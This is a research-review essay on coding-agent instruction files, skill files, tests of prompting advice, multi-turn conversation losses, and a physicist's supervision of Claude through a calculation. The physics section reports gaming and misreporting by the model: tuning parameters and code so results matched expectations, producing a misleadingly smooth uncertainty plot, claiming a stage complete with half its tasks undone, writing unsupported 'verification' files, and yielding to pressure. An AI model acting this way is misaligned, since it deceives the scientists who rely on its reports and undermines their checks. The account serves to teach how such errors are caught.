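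The other main study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured speed. It had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. Each change touched at most five files and 100 lines. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70. Median output fell by 16.6% and median input rose by about 3%, both measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

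Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct. They checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, so the saving did not come from the agent giving up, but it could have come from careless work.

### Why the two studies disagree

Only Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the files help agents succeed. The two studies conflict on effort. One found that agents with the files finished sooner and wrote less, and the other found that they took more steps and cost more.

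The choice of agent does not fully explain this, because both studies ran Codex with models from the GPT-5.2 family. The choice of files may matter more. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose files covered conventions, code structure and a description of the project, which left 26 of 89. They suggest that such a file saves the agent from exploring. Gloaguen and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it, but their tasks were often larger. Their figures for any single agent are also imprecise. GPT-5.2's average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files, but costs varied so much between tasks that this rise is uncertain.

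Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers another explanation for why two studies with different agents and tasks could reach different conclusions. A file can change the result only on tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and these tasks differ from agent to agent. This may well explain the different findings on success rates, but not those on time and cost. Khatri also describes Gloaguen's agents as Claude models, but three of the four were not.

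Khatri's own experiment used newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude passed 53.3% of its attempts without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The experiment was small enough to miss a large effect. But at least one failure came from a poor design choice that no fact about the project would have prevented. The agent had to renew a login before it expired, and it instead wrote code that tried again after the login had failed.

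One line in one file, which warned that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to matter. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt shortened from 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks in one project, and Codex showed no such gain, but the theatre's line about tests is meant to save time in the same way.

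These experiments also can't measure some of the benefits programmers want. An attempt ends when the hidden tests pass or fail, so nobody finds out whether the next build overwrites the fix or whether the site starts on the server. Gloaguen and colleagues themselves think the files are useful for specifying unusual practices. Their results are a good reason to leave out general descriptions, but a much weaker one to delete a line that has stopped a real mistake.

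### Files written by people and by models

Most coding agents have a command that examines a project and writes an instruction file for it, and their makers recommend using it. In Gloaguen's experiment, files written by developers outperformed these generated files by about 4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 26. This was one of several comparisons, so the evidence is only moderate.

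The likely reason is that a generated file repeats what the agent could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So the command may be worth using on a project with no documentation. In other projects, a person can add what the repository does not contain, such as the reason for an odd rule or a mistake an agent made last week. Using a stronger model to write the file did not reliably help.

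Research on skill files shows a larger gap. A skill file, or skill, is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as filling in a particular form or releasing a new version of a program. The instructions are kept in a folder, in a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts or reference documents. The agent uses a one-line description to decide whether to open the full instructions, so a long procedure adds little for the model to read in sessions that don't need it. Galster and colleagues found that skills were rare in the projects they studied. There were 601 in 158 repositories, and 85.5% of these skills were text with no scripts or other material attached.

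*SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with no skills, with skills people had selected, and with skills a model had written for itself in an earlier session. Across three combinations of agent and model, the selected skills raised success by 18 to 25 percentage points, and the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12. *SoK* (2026), a review that includes results from the same benchmark, reports that self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points, so the size of the harm is uncertain. It also reports that focused skills of moderate length raised success by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9.

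Selected skills probably help more than instruction files because each contains a procedure for the kind of task being tested. Ordinary users seldom have a skill that fits their task so closely. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that had to choose among relevant and irrelevant skills, or search a collection of about 34,000. The benefit shrank at each step, and when the collection did not include the skills selected for the tasks, agents did little better than with no skills.

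A model can write good skills if it improves on its first draft. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that improves its skills automatically. An agent using these skills passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% with skills selected by people, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills written without this process. Someone who asks an agent for a skill and keeps the first version should expect a result closer to the lowest figure.

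### Where else people write the skill down

An instruction file belongs to one project. More general advice about prompting comes from several kinds of sources, some more thoroughly tested than others.

| Source | Who writes it | Who tests it | How fast it dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model makers' guides | Staff of the company that sells the model | The company, which publishes few of the results | With each new model, sometimes within months |
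| Shared skill files | Model makers, project teams and individual users | Researchers, for some collections; authors can share a skill without testing it | When the tool, the procedure or the model changes |
| Personal blogs | Practitioners such as Willison | The author, on their own projects | Within a few model releases, though the date of the post warns readers |
| Question sites and forums | Anyone | Readers who try an answer, then vote or reply | As fast as blogs, but old answers keep their votes and stay in search results |

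Model makers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily find out, and they can test advice on a large scale, but they also have a product to sell. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that, for its newest models, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the product). Anthropic saw no measurable loss in its own coding tests, but it does not publish the scores or show which deletions mattered, so readers have to test the resulting advice on their own work.

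A blogger can sometimes check part of such a claim. Product Compass' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes capturing the system prompts that Claude Code sends to different models. For Opus 4.8, the prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on. The article confirms that Anthropic follows its own advice, but it doesn't test whether the shorter prompt gives better results. Blogs also preserve advice that companies later replace. In April 2026, for example, Willison (2026) copied out OpenAI's warning that developers should start afresh with GPT-5.5 instead of carrying over all their old instructions.

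Question sites and forums are most useful for specific faults, such as an error message that someone else has already encountered. An upvoted answer has helped someone, but readers often can't tell which model that person was using. Threads can also be the best record of what a tool cannot do. Galster and colleagues cite a public request on the code-hosting site GitHub as their source for saying that Claude Code does not support AGENTS.md. A thread like that becomes misleading once the company adds the feature.

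### How official advice goes out of date

The clearest reversal concerns checking. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking the model to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and describes this as a reliable way to catch errors in code and mathematics. For Claude Opus 5, the same guide advises users to delete such instructions. That model checks its work without being asked, and an old instruction to check can make it check too much, which takes longer and costs more. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to run broader tests than small tasks need, and supplies wording to limit them.

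An instruction file may still contain the old advice. Suppose a programmer added "Check everything twice before you finish" in 2025, after an agent delivered broken code. The line was sensible then, but with Opus 5 it could slow down every session. The user still needs an independent check, with or without the line.

Anthropic has also changed its advice about the instruction file itself. It used to encourage users to use CLAUDE.md to save things they wanted Claude to remember. Claude Code now saves such memories automatically, and Anthropic recommends a short file that mostly covers the project's pitfalls and leaves out whatever Claude can see in the code. Gloaguen and colleagues had recommended much the same after their experiment.

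Other advice has come back into favor. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that role definitions, which tell the model what kind of expert to be, had returned to the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.5 after people had dismissed them as outdated. Advice can also differ between a company's current pages. Anthropic warns in a July 2026 article that examples of how to use a tool can restrict its newest models, but in its general guide it still describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control the format and tone of an answer. Both may be right, since they concern different uses, but a reader who saw only one could easily apply it too widely.

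An unchanged instruction file may start to cause problems after a model upgrade, because contradictions that had no effect on an older model may affect a newer one. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in AGENTS.md and skill files, and that unclear or conflicting instructions can make it stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files for such instructions.

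A programmer can handle this by treating each line about the model's behaviour as provisional. When adding a line, the programmer can record the failure and the model involved in the commit message, which doesn't make the file any longer. When a new model arrives, the programmer deletes the line, repeats the task that once failed, and restores the line if the mistake returns. A single success proves little, so the task is worth repeating a few times if the mistake was serious.

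The right length also depends on which models a team uses. According to Product Compass, Claude Code still sent its full 2,094-word prompt to the smaller models Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, including all the old rules about comments and error handling. If some team members use a cheaper model, shortening the file to suit the strongest model may bring back mistakes the team had already fixed.

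## Which prompting advice survives testing

Official guides change their advice from model to model, and users share much more of their own, such as saying please, giving the model a role, telling it to think step by step, or offering it a tip. Most of this advice is based on someone trying a phrase and liking the answer. Answers vary between attempts, so one good answer is weak evidence that the phrase helped. A fair test requires asking the same question many times with the phrase and many times without it.

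Generative AI Labs, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, began a series of such tests in 2025. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a doctorate in the subject score 65%. Each model answered every question 100 times under each of four prompts, or 19,800 answers per model for each prompt.

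### Counting success over repeated runs

The researchers collected 100 answers to each question and used three standards for how many had to be right for the model to pass. Requiring all 100 suits work where no error is tolerable, and requiring 90 suits work where people also make occasional errors. Requiring 51 suits a user who asks several times and takes the majority answer.

The choice of standard can change the result completely. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time and each of 25 runs is independent.

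> P(all 25 right) = 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4%
>
> P(at least 13 right) ≈ 99.96%

The same model almost always passes the lenient standard but almost never the strict one. It would need to be right 97.3% of the time to have an even chance of getting all 25 right. The same arithmetic applies to a calculation with 25 steps, each right 80% of the time, unless something catches the errors along the way.

A very different model can also average 80% by always getting the same four-fifths of the questions right and always getting the rest wrong. Testers can distinguish the two models only by running the same questions repeatedly.

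| Standard over 25 runs | Share of questions passed if each run is right 80% of the time | Share passed if the model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 13 right | 99.96% | 80% |
| At least 23 right | 9.8% | 80% |
| All 25 right | 0.4% | 80% |

Asking several times and taking the majority answer helps when a model's errors vary between attempts, but not when it repeats the same error. Real models make both kinds of error. Richter and Papadakis, for instance, found coding tasks that a model misread the same way every time.

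GPT-4o passed roughly 47% of the GPQA questions at the majority standard, 36% at the 90% standard and 30% at the strictest, which requires a correct answer in all 100 attempts. Meincke and colleagues say the 30% is not clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison is too harsh, because only a guesser who picked one option per question and stuck to it would score 25%. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have practically no chance of passing even one question.

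### Politeness and answer formats

The standard prompt for this benchmark tells the model how to word its final answer. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference disappeared when a question needed only a majority of right answers to count as correct. The format instruction therefore made the answers more consistent without changing which answer the models usually gave. The report doesn't establish why, but free-form answers may vary more or may be harder to score.

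Two other prompts began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Both scored about the same as the prompt without the format instruction, which suggests that they lacked it too, so it is fairer to compare them with each other. GPT-4o did slightly better when ordered, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better when asked politely. Only one of the six differences was clearly beyond chance. At the majority standard, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please".

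The wording could make a large difference on individual questions. For GPT-4o, switching between the two openings changed the success rate by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Differences that large over 100 runs are not due to chance. But nobody could have predicted which opening would work better on a given question, and the effects cancelled out over the whole set. A user who adds "please" and sees a better answer may be right that it helped on that question, but can't conclude that it helps in general.

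### Step-by-step instructions, roles and tips

Telling a model to reason step by step before it answers, known as chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, has much better support, though for a narrower range of tasks than its popularity suggests. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, all from 2024 or earlier. The instruction helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

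Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step, is less necessary with newer models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that companies now train models on so many worked solutions that the models write out their steps unprompted, and argues that prescribing a structure may then get in the way. Anthropic similarly advises users to stop telling Opus 5 to check its work.

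The evidence on expert roles is mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which roles improved reasoning or adapted answers to a field, and a study by Zheng and colleagues in which roles did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. The Wharton test adds a small piece of evidence, since removing a standing instruction that called the model "a very intelligent assistant" had no noticeable effect on average scores.

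Zhang and colleagues still recommend roles for general conversation. In their survey, they compare a bare question about the best time to visit Paris with a version that gives the model the role of a travel guide. The second version also says that the user loves the off-season and wants simple language and reasons. Any of those additions could improve the answer without the role. A role may still be a convenient way to set the tone or level of an answer, which a test of factual accuracy would not measure.

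The advice to offer a model tips or threaten it has the weakest support. The blogger minimaxir (2024) came across threats by accident in March 2023, when adding "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions to make it obey a long list of constraints. In a later demonstration, the model behaved consistently after being offered money. Readers of the forum Hacker News disputed the result, and one argued that nobody could quantify the effect of a tip.

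Users could in principle test for themselves whether offering a model a tip improves its answers, but this takes far more runs than they would normally make. If a prompt gives a satisfactory answer half the time with or without the offer, a user who tries each version once has a one in four chance of seeing it fail without the offer and succeed with it. If the offer actually raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a tester would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

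### Whether multiple-choice tests matter for technical work

A GPQA question is multiple choice, includes all the information needed and has one correct answer. Programmers usually leave something out of their requests, and the resulting code must work with other code. The Wharton test can't show whether assigning a role makes a report more readable or whether a fixed format makes a change easier to review. Its majority standard is also hard to apply to programs, since two correct programs may have almost no lines in common.

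This objection is strongest against conclusions about roles and formats, because those affect qualities that a multiple-choice test doesn't score. It is weaker against conclusions about politeness, because "please" adds no information about the task and there is no obvious reason for it to help more with a long program than with a physics question. In tests where models wrote real code, the additions that helped were informative, such as the library documentation in Ashik's experiment and the more precise task descriptions in Gloaguen's.

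Answers also vary from run to run in technical work, where this may matter more because people generally use the first answer they get. One of the largest experiments on open-ended tasks found that the way a user delivers a request can make this variation much worse.

### One request spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete requests into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving word problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In one word problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long Jay will take to be ready, and later messages supply the other details one at a time. The right answer is five hours, but a model that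 answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three.

A second model played the user, choosing which piece of the request to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The researchers tested 15 models released by spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each request ten times in each form. On average, splitting the request cut a model's score by 39%. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

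Splitting a request into pieces mainly made the models less reliable. The researchers ran each request ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile of the scores) with a bad one (the 10th). Good runs scored 16% lower when the request was split, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, barely helped with split requests. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's gap shrank to 2.8 points when it had the whole request at once but stayed near 30 when the request was split.

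Laban and colleagues also tried several ways of delivering the same details to two of the models on four of the tasks.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original request in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, repeating all the earlier pieces each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
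| One piece per message, then all of them again in a final message | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The list did nearly as well as the original, so the rewording did little harm. In both the list and the last row, the model receives one message containing every detail, but in the last row that message comes at the end of an old conversation. The old conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 18, even though it had given them several chances to answer and ended as soon as an answer was right. This is good evidence for Willison's habit of starting a new conversation, provided that the new one opens with the complete request.

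The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. The user should read the result first, because it can include the model's assumptions along with the user's requirements.

The loss appeared even when the researchers split a request across just two messages. It did not appear in translation, where each message added two sentences to a document and the model could translate them without revising the earlier ones. So a long conversation about separate small jobs is less of a concern than a short one in which each message changes the same piece of work.

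The simulated user never objected to a wrong assumption, whereas a person who read "three hours" might well mention the melting. That would make the simulated conversations go worse than real ones. But the simulated user also supplied every necessary detail in the end, which people often don't, and that would make them go better. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, but they did not test this with people.

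### Repeats on newer models

The effect persists in newer models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks with such models and put the pieces in a logical order, in case the shuffled order had caused the confusion. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 95% to 61%. When another model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. One rule the rewriting model had learned from earlier failures was to keep only the details the user had supplied and ignore the assistant's replies, which is also sensible advice for a person writing such a summary.

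Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because a request given in fragments leaves the user's intention ambiguous. But the model has every detail by the last message, and the models in the 2025 experiment did well when they got the same pieces in a list. Training also helped in *Found in Conversation* (2026), where the small model Llama-3.1-8B went from 44.7% to 71.7% on split requests after learning, among other things, not to answer until it had enough information. If companies train their main models this way, restarting may become unnecessary.

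The advice to give a model the complete request at once was still useful in September 2026. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on all six tasks. Splitting the request lowered performance, by amounts that varied with the task and the model. The models that did best with a complete request did not always handle a split one best.

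The researchers then looked for the source of the harm by replacing the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and having it write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by an average of only 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the benefit did not come from a shorter conversation. In 63.7% of a sample of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one of the model's replies could be replaced on its own to improve the result. That figure probably overstates the benefit, since the researchers tried about six replies per conversation and some improvements would have come by chance. The small average gain suggests that removing the model's old answers isn't enough if the user's requirements stay scattered across the conversation.

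Two other studies extend the result to different settings. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persists when a model can retrieve documents, partly because searching with only part of a question retrieves different documents. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) avoided the artificial user by using 238 threads of real patients' questions. GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. But the follow-ups may have been harder, and the published scores don't include the same questions asked in a new conversation with all the background.

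### A checklist for the first message

If the first message should be complete, a checklist might help people write it. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for summaries, explanations, travel plans and code: a bare request, a prompt written from a checklist covering rules or a role, the context, and the answer format, and a version in which the model had to ask up to three questions before starting. The 72 trials gave these averages.

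| Prompt | Score out of 8 | Exchanges | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare request | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Questions first | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

Scores for code rose most, from 4.67 with the bare request to 7.83 with the checklist. But the bare request was "Generate code for user input", while the checklist prompt asked for a Python program that tests whether a text reads the same backwards, ignoring spaces and capitals. No model could have guessed that task from the bare request, so the comparison shows that people who say what they want are more likely to get it, but is little evidence for the checklist itself. None of the published checklist prompts gives the model a role, so the study is no evidence that roles help.

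The scores are also subjective. The researchers graded the answers themselves, knowing which prompt had produced each one, and a different person handled each product. The lower token count is more objective. The checklist prompts were longer, but they led to shorter answers because they listed what to leave out. The paper doesn't give the model versions, so it is hard to date the results more precisely than 2026.

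Asking the model for questions first worked slightly better than the checklist with Claude and much worse with Grok, whose final answers sometimes strayed from the task. This approach is useful when people don't know what to specify, as in Reed's interviews. But it spreads the request over several messages, and models performed worse under that arrangement in the conversation experiments. Reed's written specification avoids this problem by putting the answers back together in one place.

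### Sorting the advice

The tests of politeness and format instructions used models from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. Tests on models released from 2024 through 2026 support the advice to state the whole request.

| Advice | Verdict | Evidence and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put every requirement in one message | Still helps | Laban and colleagues, 15 models to spring 2025; Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2; Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 |
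| Restart with a complete prompt when a conversation goes wrong | Still helps | Direct comparison on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only; the underlying problem persists in the 2026 models |
| Specify the form of the answer | Depends on the task; gave steadier answers, but the same majority answer | Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Depends on the task; helps in mathematics and logic, less so with models that reason unprompted | *To CoT or not to CoT?*, 14 models to 2024 |
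| Have the model ask questions first | Depends on the task and the model; most useful when the user can't yet say what is needed | Ghosh, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, versions not given |
| Assign an expert role | Depends on the task; may suit tone, with no reliable gain in factual accuracy | Mixed studies up to May 2026 |
| Say please, or give orders | No dependable benefit | Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini |
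| Offer tips or make threats | No good evidence of a benefit | minimaxir, disputed demonstrations from 2023 and 2024 |

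## A physicist supervising a model through a research calculation

The tests of prompting advice used questions with known answers. A scientist who asks a model for a new result has no known answer to compare it with, so they have to check it using their knowledge of the subject. *Vibe physics*, published by Anthropic, is an unusually full account of doing this by Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who works on quantum field theory. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research paper in the last two weeks of December 2025.

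### The problem and the plan

When an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number from 0 to 1 that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 if all the particles fly out along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in all directions. With only three particles, it can't exceed 3/4, which it reaches when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees to one another.

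The simplest approximation allows for only three particles, so it predicts a distribution that drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation adds a fourth particle, and its prediction rises towards infinity just above 3/4. This spike is an artefact, which physicists remove by resummation. They add up the largest terms from every level of approximation and get a smooth curve. Schwartz and colleagues had already done this for two similar quantities. Schwartz chose the C-parameter because the method was established and he was confident he could do the calculation himself, much as he would choose a first project for a second-year graduate student.

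The physicist first gave the leading models the whole job in one prompt, and they all failed. He then made it a rule to direct Claude Code only by typing instructions. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by other models.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan. Schwartz had them merge the drafts, and Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude Code did one task at a time, wrote each result in a separate file, and read its earlier summaries before going on. The project therefore never depended on one very long conversation. Schwartz says the seven stages took about two and a half hours to run. By the end of the third day, 65 of the tasks were complete and he had a 20-page draft.

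The project took two weeks, 270 sessions, 110 drafts and, by Schwartz's estimate, 50 to 60 hours of his own time. He thinks the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, and describes the gain as tenfold. By those figures the work went between six and eleven times faster, so "tenfold" is near the top of his range. Nobody did the calculation without a model, so there is no measured time to compare with his estimate.

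### What went wrong

The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it, he discovered that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. After a few more days of corrections, Claude reported no further errors no matter how he asked.

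Schwartz then asked for a plot with an uncertainty band. Physicists draw such a band by varying the energy scales that the calculation leaves free and seeing how far the answer moves. Claude judged the variations of one scale too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked exactly as Schwartz had hoped, and in hindsight he called it too good. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), varies that scale by a factor of two in each direction and finds an uncertainty of about 15% to 20% where the C-parameter is just above 3/4. The correct plot looks much like the fake one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

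The most serious error came at the beginning, in the factorization formula. Such a formula splits the calculation into parts, such as the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation, which physicists work out separately and then combine. Claude had copied one part from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything later in the paper depended on it. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural, and it took him hours to establish that it was the problem. He got it fixed by telling Claude, in two sentences, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it must derive a new function from first principles.

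He also describes a long run of smaller errors.

| What Claude did | How it came to light |
| --- | --- |
| Declared the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | Schwartz noticed that half the tasks were missing |
| Put formulas in the draft that did not match its own notes | He made it compare the draft with each task file in turn |
| Wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper | He challenged the documents |
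| Asserted, without deriving it, how low-energy radiation changes C | The setup looked wrong to him, and he told it to start from scratch |
| Simplified a formula in the code so that it matched the expected result automatically | Hours of debugging |
| Misapplied a standard convention and left a stray log(4π) | He went through the calculation himself, after GPT and Gemini had missed it |

A careful person who knew no physics could have caught the first two. Catching the others took someone who knew roughly what the answer should look like or was willing to redo the work. Schwartz also told Claude in his instruction file to either show each calculation or say "I don't know". He found that such rules helped a little, but not enough.

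### The checks, one by one

Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to make. Once given a check that is standard in the field, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes, and each check exposed bugs in the equations or the code.

To check limiting cases, the user puts in values for which the answer is already known. For example, a formula in the finished paper gives C as 3/2 times a sum over pairs of particles, divided by the square of the total of all the momentum sizes. Each pair contributes the product of its two momentum sizes and the squared sine of the angle between them. For two particles flying apart in opposite directions, the sine is zero and so is C, which is correct. For three particles at 120 degrees with equal momenta, each momentum is 1/3 of the total, so each pair contributes 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/12. Three pairs make 1/4, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 3/8. But the correct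 answer is 3/4, which the paper derives from a different formula about a page later.

The factor should be 3 if the sum counts each pair once. The error, in the version dated January 7, 2026, was still there after 110 drafts. It looks harmless because the derivation of 3/4 doesn't use this formula. The first limit couldn't reveal the error because the formula gives zero there whatever the factor is, so at least one case with a nonzero answer is worth trying. The arithmetic needs no expertise, but the user has to know what the answer should be.

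A wrong formula can also pass a limit check. Resummed results must reduce to the ordinary approximation when the resummation is switched off. Claude's simplified code multiplied the ordinary approximation by a correction factor, so it would pass this check whenever the factor was 1, regardless of whether the physics was right.

**Checking units** means confirming that both sides of an equation have the same units. It takes a minute, and anyone who remembers school physics can do it for simple formulas. It catches a missing or extra power of mass or energy, for example, but not a wrong sign or numerical factor. Schwartz does not mention using it, and it would not have caught Claude's error about low-energy radiation. Claude had assumed that the change in C was proportional to ω/Q, the energy of the radiation divided by the total energy. The paper's formula is 4k²/(k⁰Q), where k is the momentum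 out of the plane of the three jets and k⁰ is the energy of the radiation. Particle physicists measure momentum and energy in the same units, so both expressions are pure numbers, as C must be.

**An independent numerical calculation.** Schwartz had Claude compare its formulas with EVENT2, an old program that simulates these collisions. The simulation doesn't use the new derivation, so it can expose wrong factors, signs and missing terms. But Claude also wrote the scripts that made the comparison, struggled with factors of 2 in them, and was adjusting parameters to get agreement. The check is independent only if the person fixes the comparison beforehand and sees the unadjusted numbers. It also misses anything smaller than the statistical noise in the simulation. A non-expert can't easily set up a simulation like this one, but can put numbers into both sides of an algebraic step. (Research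 code needs checks of its own, which come later.)

One way to check a step is to have the model derive it again in a fresh session. When Schwartz told Claude to redo the low-energy radiation calculation from scratch, it found that the effect was quadratic, though it had earlier said it was linear. He doesn't say whether he opened a new session for this, but the experiments on long conversations are a good reason to do so. Repeating the derivation catches mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes every time. If the two final answers differ, a non-expert can tell that at least one is wrong, but usually not which.

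**Comparison with known results.** In 1997 the physicists Catani and Webber worked out the strongest term in the behaviour just above 3/4, and the new calculation gives the same coefficient. This is good evidence for the part the two calculations share, but it doesn't test the new parts, which are the reason for writing the paper. The match is also less convincing because Claude had read Catani and Webber's paper as one of its first tasks, so it already had the expected answer. Resemblance to a known result can even be a sign of error, as it was with the factorization formula. A non-expert can look up a published number but may not realise that it belongs to a slightly different problem.

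**Asking a second model.** Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check detailed write-ups of every calculation, and the models caught one another's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, although the paper's abstract credits Claude with all the calculations. Agreement among the three was encouraging but not conclusive, because models trained on much the same textbooks can make the same mistake, as all three did with the log(4π).

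When a second model checks a paper or calculation, someone still has to judge its objections. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to search published papers and announced 872 major errors. An astrophysicist colleague of Durrett's examined a few that concerned papers he knew. One was a claim that simulations matched observations, which he thought perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the errors were the model's own and that experts had spent their time correcting them. The colleague had a stake in the matter because he was an author of one of the papers that the project cited as criticism, and a few cases can't establish the overall rate of false alarms.

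Asking the same model to check again can miss errors, and pressing it can bias its answer. Schwartz found that Claude would stop after finding one error, so he repeated the request until it found nothing new. But if he pressed it long enough on one point, it gave him the answer he seemed to want.

### Fifty calculations by newer models

Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and models have become much more reliable at calculation itself. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Many adapt a published calculation, for instance by changing the number of dimensions, so the methods are known but the answer isn't available anywhere. Five agents attempted each problem without hints, once with web search and once without, and were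 graded only on their final answers.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. The one problem it missed, which no agent solved, gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The solution depends partly on wordplay.

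At first the researchers marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answers were right. So an expert who disagrees with a strong model now has to recheck both calculations. I would not read the final score as proof that the answer key is perfect, though, because a mistake shared by Astra and the specialists would not have prompted a second look.

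The weaker agents' errors resemble those Claude made in December 2025. On a four-dimensional problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them. Opus 5.5's errors were subtler, but in one case it took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt. So it is still worth checking that the inputs and formulas belong to the problem, and a non-expert can check the inputs.

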